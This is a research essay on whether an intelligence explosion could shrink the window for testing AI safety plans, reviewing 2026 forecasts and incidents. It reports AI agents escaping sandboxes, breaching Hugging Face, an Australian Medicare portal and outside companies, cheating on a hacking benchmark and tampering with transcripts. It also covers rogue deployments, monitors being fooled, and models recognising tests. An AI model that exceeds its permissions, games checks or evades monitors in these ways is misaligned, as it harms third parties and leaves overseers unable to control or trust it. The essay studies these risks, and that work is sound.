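### Ideas are cheap, experiments may not be

A million automated researchers could have many ideas a day and still have to wait for chips to test them. How much this slows progress depends on how easily a company can replace experiments with thought. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. But if they can test an idea only in a large training run, adding more researchers won't help much.

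Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and they estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, from how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response. If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how much research can be done, however many researchers there are.

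The next table shows how much research a company would get from 100 times the labour and no extra compute. For illustration only, it assumes that labour and compute start out equally important.

| σ | Increase in research |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible. They also tried a version in which experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Progress then depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, and more efficient algorithms don't raise that number, because they improve the experiments and the frontier models equally. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers are useless without more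 experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

So the same data support opposite answers, depending on an assumption that nobody has tested well. Chan's team leaves the question open too. Researchers can already extrapolate from small models to large ones, as Hoffmann's team did for Chinchilla, and AI might get better at this. But some ideas may show their value only at full scale.

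The data are also thin, with 27 observations, one per company per year. A press report put OpenAI's spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which they admit could make the estimate badly wrong. The estimate more favorable to an explosion also depends on how they calculated the price of compute. A different calculation lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold at which an explosion becomes plausible.

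If σ is about 1, r has to be higher for progress to accelerate with compute fixed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* gave labour a weight of 55% in software research and compute 45%. Only the labour part grows when compute is fixed, so r, treated as the return to labour and compute together, would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The central estimate for language models, 1.9, is just above that threshold, and 1.2 is below it.

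A shortage of experiments would keep AI from crossing a wide gap in weeks, but companies would still buy chips and improve software at roughly today's rate. At that rate, the tenfold gap would last about 11 months, as in the earlier example where compute grew 4.5-fold and software efficiency tripled each year.

### Cleverer or just cheaper?

Simple growth models assume that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much of that work it does per unit of compute. An intelligence explosion needs both to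 improve fast enough.

Suppose every research task is essential and AI can do 90% of them. Human researchers can then concentrate on the remaining 10%, but that speeds up research at most tenfold, even if AI does its share instantly. Greater efficiency can't raise that limit unless AI can also do more of the tasks. If AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, the fixed stock of chips limits the speedup, because the same compute has to be divided among more kinds of work.

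For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023 and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli then calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still done by people. The resulting estimate of the returns to capability is 3.45.

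| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations.

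This partly answers the worry about tasks that resist automation, since AI seems to be taking them over quickly enough. Chan and colleagues had only indirect evidence on this point, from a model in which fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome the bottleneck. But Tadepalli assumes a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a person. If AI struggles with tasks that need judgement, even short ones, as METR's recent tests suggest it might, those tasks could hold up research for longer.

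The rate of efficiency progress is the biggest unknown. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli drew on four estimates of this rate, ranging from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Published central estimates of the returns to software research are also close to the threshold for an explosion, ranging from about 0.8, from computer chess, to 4.

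Returns of 1.07 would also produce a very gradual explosion. At Tadepalli's central rate, software efficiency takes about nine months to double, twice as long as Chan's team assumed. Even with λ at 1, the highest value the model allows, each doubling would take about 96% as long as the last, so the pace of progress would take some 15 years to rise tenfold, though it could accelerate faster for a while as AI took over work from people. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, crossing a tenfold gap in efficiency at the start would take more than two years. A mathematical explosion is therefore compatible with Park's picture, in which researchers have time to learn.

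The model leaves out compute for experiments, so a shortage of that compute could prevent an explosion even where both returns exceed 1. It also assumes that AI never automates all research, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient. This last simplification could make the model underestimate the chance of an explosion.

### Three-month training runs

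Even a perfect AI researcher has to wait for training runs to finish, and the longest now take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that the *generation time*, the time needed for one cycle of AI self-improvement, matters more than most models reflect.

In 1985, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI took over the work of doubling computing speed and each doubling halved the time to the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, speed would become infinite after four years. But if each round of improvement takes at least three months, no more than four fit into a year, however fast the machines become, and speed never becomes infinite. Progress can still accelerate dramatically, because each round may bring a larger improvement than the last.

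Larger improvements per round are a problem because they could leave no model inside the gap. If research ran at ten times today's pace and each new model took three months to train, successive models would be two and a half years of present progress apart. At the Epoch index's rate since September 2024, that is about 35 points, enough to skip a 14-point gap. Slow training runs would therefore delay the next system without giving researchers one inside the gap to study. Ord similarly argues that society would lose its chance to learn from the harm done by AI of intermediate power.

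Companies could avoid some of the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining. More efficient training would also let them reach a given level of ability sooner. Both would speed up the loop, but repeated upgrades would at least leave a series of intermediate versions. It's unclear how far either method can go.

### Naam's doubts and Patel's replies

Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is much too weak to cause runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimates from current data that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple loop as weak as he estimates, each improvement would lead to further improvements totaling only 11% to 25% of the original. Naam still expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

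He argues that, because of diminishing returns, keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also thinks returns diminish sharply even where figures about AI's use in research look impressive. For example, a company may have AI write nearly all its code and still not make discoveries much faster if writing code was only a small part of the work.

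Chan and colleagues cite the same July 2026 economic model that Naam's figure rests on. They agree with him that AI's productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year. If the loop doubled in strength every six months, it would become five to ten times stronger in 14 to 20 months. Nobody has measured how fast it is strengthening, so a shortfall of that size is less reassuring than it sounds.

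One of Naam's arguments, made in September, was that there were no signs of acceleration, but in November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is wary of that estimate because of its substantial uncertainty, the redacted evidence and Anthropic's approaching stock market launch. Faster progress also doesn't prove that AI research can keep speeding itself up. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expected a year or more of rapid progress with AI's help but no fast takeoff.

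The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, has shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected it by 2030 and thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even months. His main reason was AI's success in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics.

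Patel replied to many readers' objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader, who uses AI at work every day, had seen nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel accepted that AI is still worse than people at most jobs. GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics, he said, but can't edit his videos. He argued that AI only needs to be good at AI research, because better research then produces systems that are better at everything else. He expects this to bring as much progress in one year as there was in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. A gap that would have lasted 12 months at the average pace of those six years would then last about two months.

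Another critic, Cindy Wu, replied that somebody has to define good measures of progress before AI can improve on them, and that AI will otherwise learn to game the measures. Patel pointed to several that he considers hard to game:

- how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen
- how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game
- whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity

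He added that methods developed for narrow tests often prove useful elsewhere. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it now also generates images.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI research has no checkable results, but it doesn't show how much of the research those results cover. A model's loss can fall without much effect on the skills people care about. AI researchers regularly discover that a model with a better score isn't a better model, whereas mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. METR's recent finding that models couldn't design a single useful evaluation also supports Wu, since choosing what to measure is part of the work AI would have to take over.

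Wu also thought Patel had skipped over how hard it is to produce training data. He answered with a study he had funded, in which a Princeton student compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and most of the gains came from filtering text and generating new text. Machine-learning researchers do that work without being experts in other fields, so an AI that could replace them could do it too. This makes data less of a bottleneck in pretraining, but Chan and colleagues point out that progress in fields such as biology may still have to wait for slow, costly real-world feedback.

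### The odds before 2029

In a conversation that Patel hosted in late November, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 50% or more. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a software-only explosion a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years and said this was their main disagreement. He thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that AI could achieve such large efficiency gains from a fixed stock of chips and data. His median date for full automation is 2040.

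Kokotajlo thinks that companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal. He expects present weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that. His forecast therefore depends on two uncertain steps, full automation and the acceleration that follows, and the estimates of r bear only on the second.

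The Astral Codex Ten essay *My AI Opinions* gives odds for the length of a period closer to takeoff, from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than four years and 75% that it takes less than ten. If the gap between AI that could exploit safety plans and AI that could cause extinction without them falls inside this period, it could last for years or for a few weeks.

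Suppose that, for Park's researchers, such a gap would last 12 months without an intelligence explosion and one month with one, and that each attempt at a safety plan takes three months. At Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion, the gap still lasts almost ten months on average, but there is a one-in-five chance that AI leaves it before the first attempt is finished. At a 50% chance, the average falls to six and a half months, and the chance of not finishing even one attempt rises to one in two. Noah Smith doubts that the explosion deserves so much attention (*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith, 2026). In his introduction to Naam's essay, he wrote that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without one. But an explosion would matter to anyone who needs to test a safety plan and then fix it, because a 12-month gap leaves time for four attempts and a one-month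 gap is too short for one.

Automated researchers might also shorten each attempt by working on safety as well as capabilities. If an attempt took a week instead of three months, four would fit into even a one-month gap. But the AI systems doing that work would have to know the safety plans, and some would be writing them. Park's researchers could then make repeated attempts only by giving up the secrecy that he thought could make those attempts succeed.

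## How close are present systems to doing serious damage unaided?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of several companies and at least one government without anyone telling them to. The known damage was small. It is harder to judge whether the same agents could have done worse, and the answer depends on how severe the damage in question is.

| Level of damage | Meaning | Have leading systems passed the unaided threshold? |
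|---|---|---|
| Minor | People can repair it within days or weeks | Yes |
| Serious | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, but society recovers | Possibly, for cyberattacks |
| Irreversible | A permanent loss of control over AI, or human extinction | Probably not |

The figures in the middle row come from California's law on frontier AI. "Unaided" means only that the AI doesn't know the safety plans, so it can pass the unaided threshold while relying on computing power and internet access that people gave it.

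### The agents that entered Hugging Face

The largest known incident began during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models running with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated test environment in July. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chan and colleagues put the number of agents at roughly 1,200, all of which were supposed to be working separately.

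The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions over five days. The agents reached five customer datasets, a database and some of the company's source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped, though the agents may have been able to make one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the systems of a Modal Labs customer and a user's account on another service.

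OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. After another alert, OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. None of the agents had told anyone. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

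The incident is also rare evidence of what AI systems do with published material about how people test them. The test, ExploitGym, has a public paper and public code, and some agents read both after getting online. The code helped most agents get the right answers by cheating. But the paper also describes a check on how an answer was found, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. In many cases, agents that had held the right answer for days kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy this missing check, without improving their scores.

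Park was right that AI systems would look up such documents and plan around them. A paper about a test is close to a safety plan, though not quite the same. But the agents had already escaped from their test environment when they read it, so the paper didn't give them the ability to do damage. It seems to have made the damage worse by misleading them, a harm from publication that neither Park nor Jay discussed.

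### Medicare and the other tests

In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files, but the government didn't believe the agent had accessed any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

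Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who revealed the breach in late September, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described delays within the government as well. A lag of about three months matters for learning from small accidents, because leading systems could cross a three-point gap on the Epoch index before such a warning arrived.

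Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By September, Anthropic had found a fourth. An outside partner had built all the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The results varied:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
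- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

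Most of the runs behind that number probably gave the model no chance to reach a real target, so it may make the behaviour look rarer than it is. A better guide is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That's about one run in five, though with so few runs the true rate could be roughly 11% to 35%. The institute had asked the model to attack a simulated network, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

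### Has the gap closed for minor damage?

These systems didn't need safety plans to do minor damage, so by Jay's third condition, keeping the plans secret would not have prevented it. The gap has closed for minor damage because leading systems have passed both thresholds.

The models had probably read plenty of safety research during training, which may have helped them, and nobody has repeated the tests with a model that hadn't. But Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its four incidents, and knowing how people look for misbehaviour is of little use to a system that isn't hiding any. The case is less clear for OpenAI's agents, because Chan and colleagues report that they tried to tamper with their own transcripts. OpenAI's account suggests that this was aimed mostly at the automatic grader.

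The incidents don't show that the gap was narrow. A system above the unaided threshold, U, is also above the plan-aided threshold, P, and we can't tell from the incidents how long earlier systems spent between the two. The companies had also turned off or reduced many of the safeguards that a released model would have. Knowing how a monitor works doesn't help an AI if the monitor is off, so P and U are the same for that monitor. A test without safeguards will therefore tend to make Jay's view look right.

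Anthropic found that the safeguards it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so both thresholds are higher for a released model. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen also caught this behaviour reliably, but newer monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. These findings are useful to other developers, and they are also the kind of detail Park wanted to keep from AI systems. Anthropic also published the whole Mythos 5 transcript so that others could study it.

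### Attacks by people who use AI

People can also use AI to do damage on purpose. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' hacking abilities soon, so criminals may get similar tools.

When an AI helps a criminal hack into a hospital, the harmful aim comes from the criminal, so the attack is little evidence that the AI is misaligned. It is better evidence of the AI's ability, but a person may still choose the target, notice when the AI is stuck and decide what to do with stolen data. An AI acting alone would have to do all of that itself, so it would need to be more capable to do the same damage than an AI working with a person.

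The difference is even larger for biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A known weapon could kill more than 50 people, so a person with AI's help may already be close to doing serious damage. An AI acting alone would still have to find a person or machine to do the laboratory work.

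### Could an AI do serious damage by itself?

The damage an AI has done is a poor measure of what it could do. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent decided against deleting or rebooting the company's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks", though it went on using the access it had stolen. By then the agents had administrator-level or near-administrator control over several groups of Hugging Face servers, and they could probably have caused much more disruption.

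Even so, wiping one company's servers might do far less than $1 billion of damage. Companies keep backups, and a destructive attack gets noticed much sooner than one that quietly copies files. An AI would probably have to hit many organisations at once, or one on which many others depend, and keep going while defenders responded. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is the best reason to think that a leading system might manage this. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports no sign that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. But an attack could do $1 billion of damage without new techniques if it exploited old weaknesses in enough places.

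Relying on AI systems to hold back would also be unwise. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack once it realised that its targets were real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on. Newer models do better but are still not safe. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If ten independent agents each had a 30% chance of taking such an action, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 97%.

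Safety plans might matter more for serious damage than for minor damage, because a serious attack has to continue for longer without being stopped. An alert stopped the Hugging Face incident. An AI that knew what triggers such alerts might have lasted longer, though a capable enough AI could have guessed. The incident can't show how much difference this knowledge would have made, because OpenAI missed or dismissed earlier signs for weeks, which helped the agents more than reading a plan could have.

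### Could AI systems resist a shutdown?

To do irreversible damage, an AI has to keep operating after people notice it and try to stop it. METR, a research group, studied an early step towards this in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how those companies used them. It examined whether the conditions existed for a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

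METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. According to the report, they couldn't hide one of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

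The "motive" METR described was to finish a task, or appear to finish it, rather than to take over. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to do this. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent might therefore start a rogue deployment for the sake of a task, then have no particular reason to defend it once the task was over.

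The Hugging Face incident two months later was a kind of test of these conclusions. It wasn't a rogue deployment in the full sense, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, but they were acting without authorisation on a large scale. They went unstopped for weeks while nobody was investigating properly. Once OpenAI investigated properly, it uncovered what they were doing within about a day. This fits METR's distinction between starting something unauthorised and hiding it from people who are looking.

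METR also ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring how much it helps an attacker to know a safety plan. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, playing the part of a misaligned AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. This suggests that somebody who knows a monitoring system well can beat it without extraordinary ability, which seems to support Park. However, the experiment gives only a rough idea of P for a human attacker and no idea of U, because METR didn't compare this researcher with an equally skilled one who had no inside knowledge.

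METR also thought that monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have exposed the attack almost immediately. The most capable models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR concluded that beating the monitors would be very hard for them. This kind of check doesn't depend much on secrecy, because an AI that can't do the work without writing down its thoughts gains little from knowing that somebody will read them. Both thresholds stay high as long as models need to reason in writing and what they write is honest enough to be useful.

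On the other hand, METR found that agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and modelling adversaries than at work that is easy to check. Like the models' failure to design useful evaluations, this suggests a wide gap, here at the irreversible level. But few people would expect AI to stay bad at stealth forever, and if stealth quickly catches up with its other skills, the gap could shrink before any system reaches it.

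The report is also getting old, since it covered February and March. If the length of task AI can handle has doubled every four months, leading systems can now do tasks about four times as long as they could then. In METR (2026), a summary of pre-release tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. An AI that still needs human researchers has a strong practical reason not to disempower them yet, though it might need them only to improve further, not to survive.

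### What does a "low" risk rating mean?

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic rated the overall misalignment risk from one of its models as "very low", though higher than before. In August it raised its general rating for harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity incidents were the reason. The rating has stayed at "low" for each major model since, including Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating but complains that Anthropic's risk decisions come down to "vibes", because nobody has said what result would change them.

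A model that can do serious damage may still get a low rating, because the rating also depends on how likely the model is to be misaligned and how well the safeguards would work. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did. The reassurance therefore comes mostly from evidence that the models don't intend serious harm, and less from confidence that people could stop them if they did. Park and Jay were asking about a model that is already misaligned, so the judgement about safeguards is the relevant one for them.

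The evidence about the models' aims also calls for caution. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed in the incidents. The August report concedes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and cheema notes that this recognition appeared to affect the model's behaviour in 43% of audits of Mythos 5.2. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 in the simulated incidents, but they took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to the real world.

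Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately but doesn't publish an ability threshold for either. An earlier Anthropic report listed eight routes to catastrophic harm, including an AI copying itself outside the company, a lasting rogue deployment inside the company, and sabotage of decisions within a major government. These routes require quite different skills, so there may be several thresholds for irreversible damage. Knowing the safety plans may also help much more on some routes than on others.

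Anthropic's "low" rating applied to its own models as they were. Christiano's estimate of close to a 10% risk of takeover within a year, which is hard to reconcile with any ordinary meaning of "low", also covered systems that nobody had built yet. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, the next model could pass a threshold that the current one is well short of, and a low rating today would give little warning.
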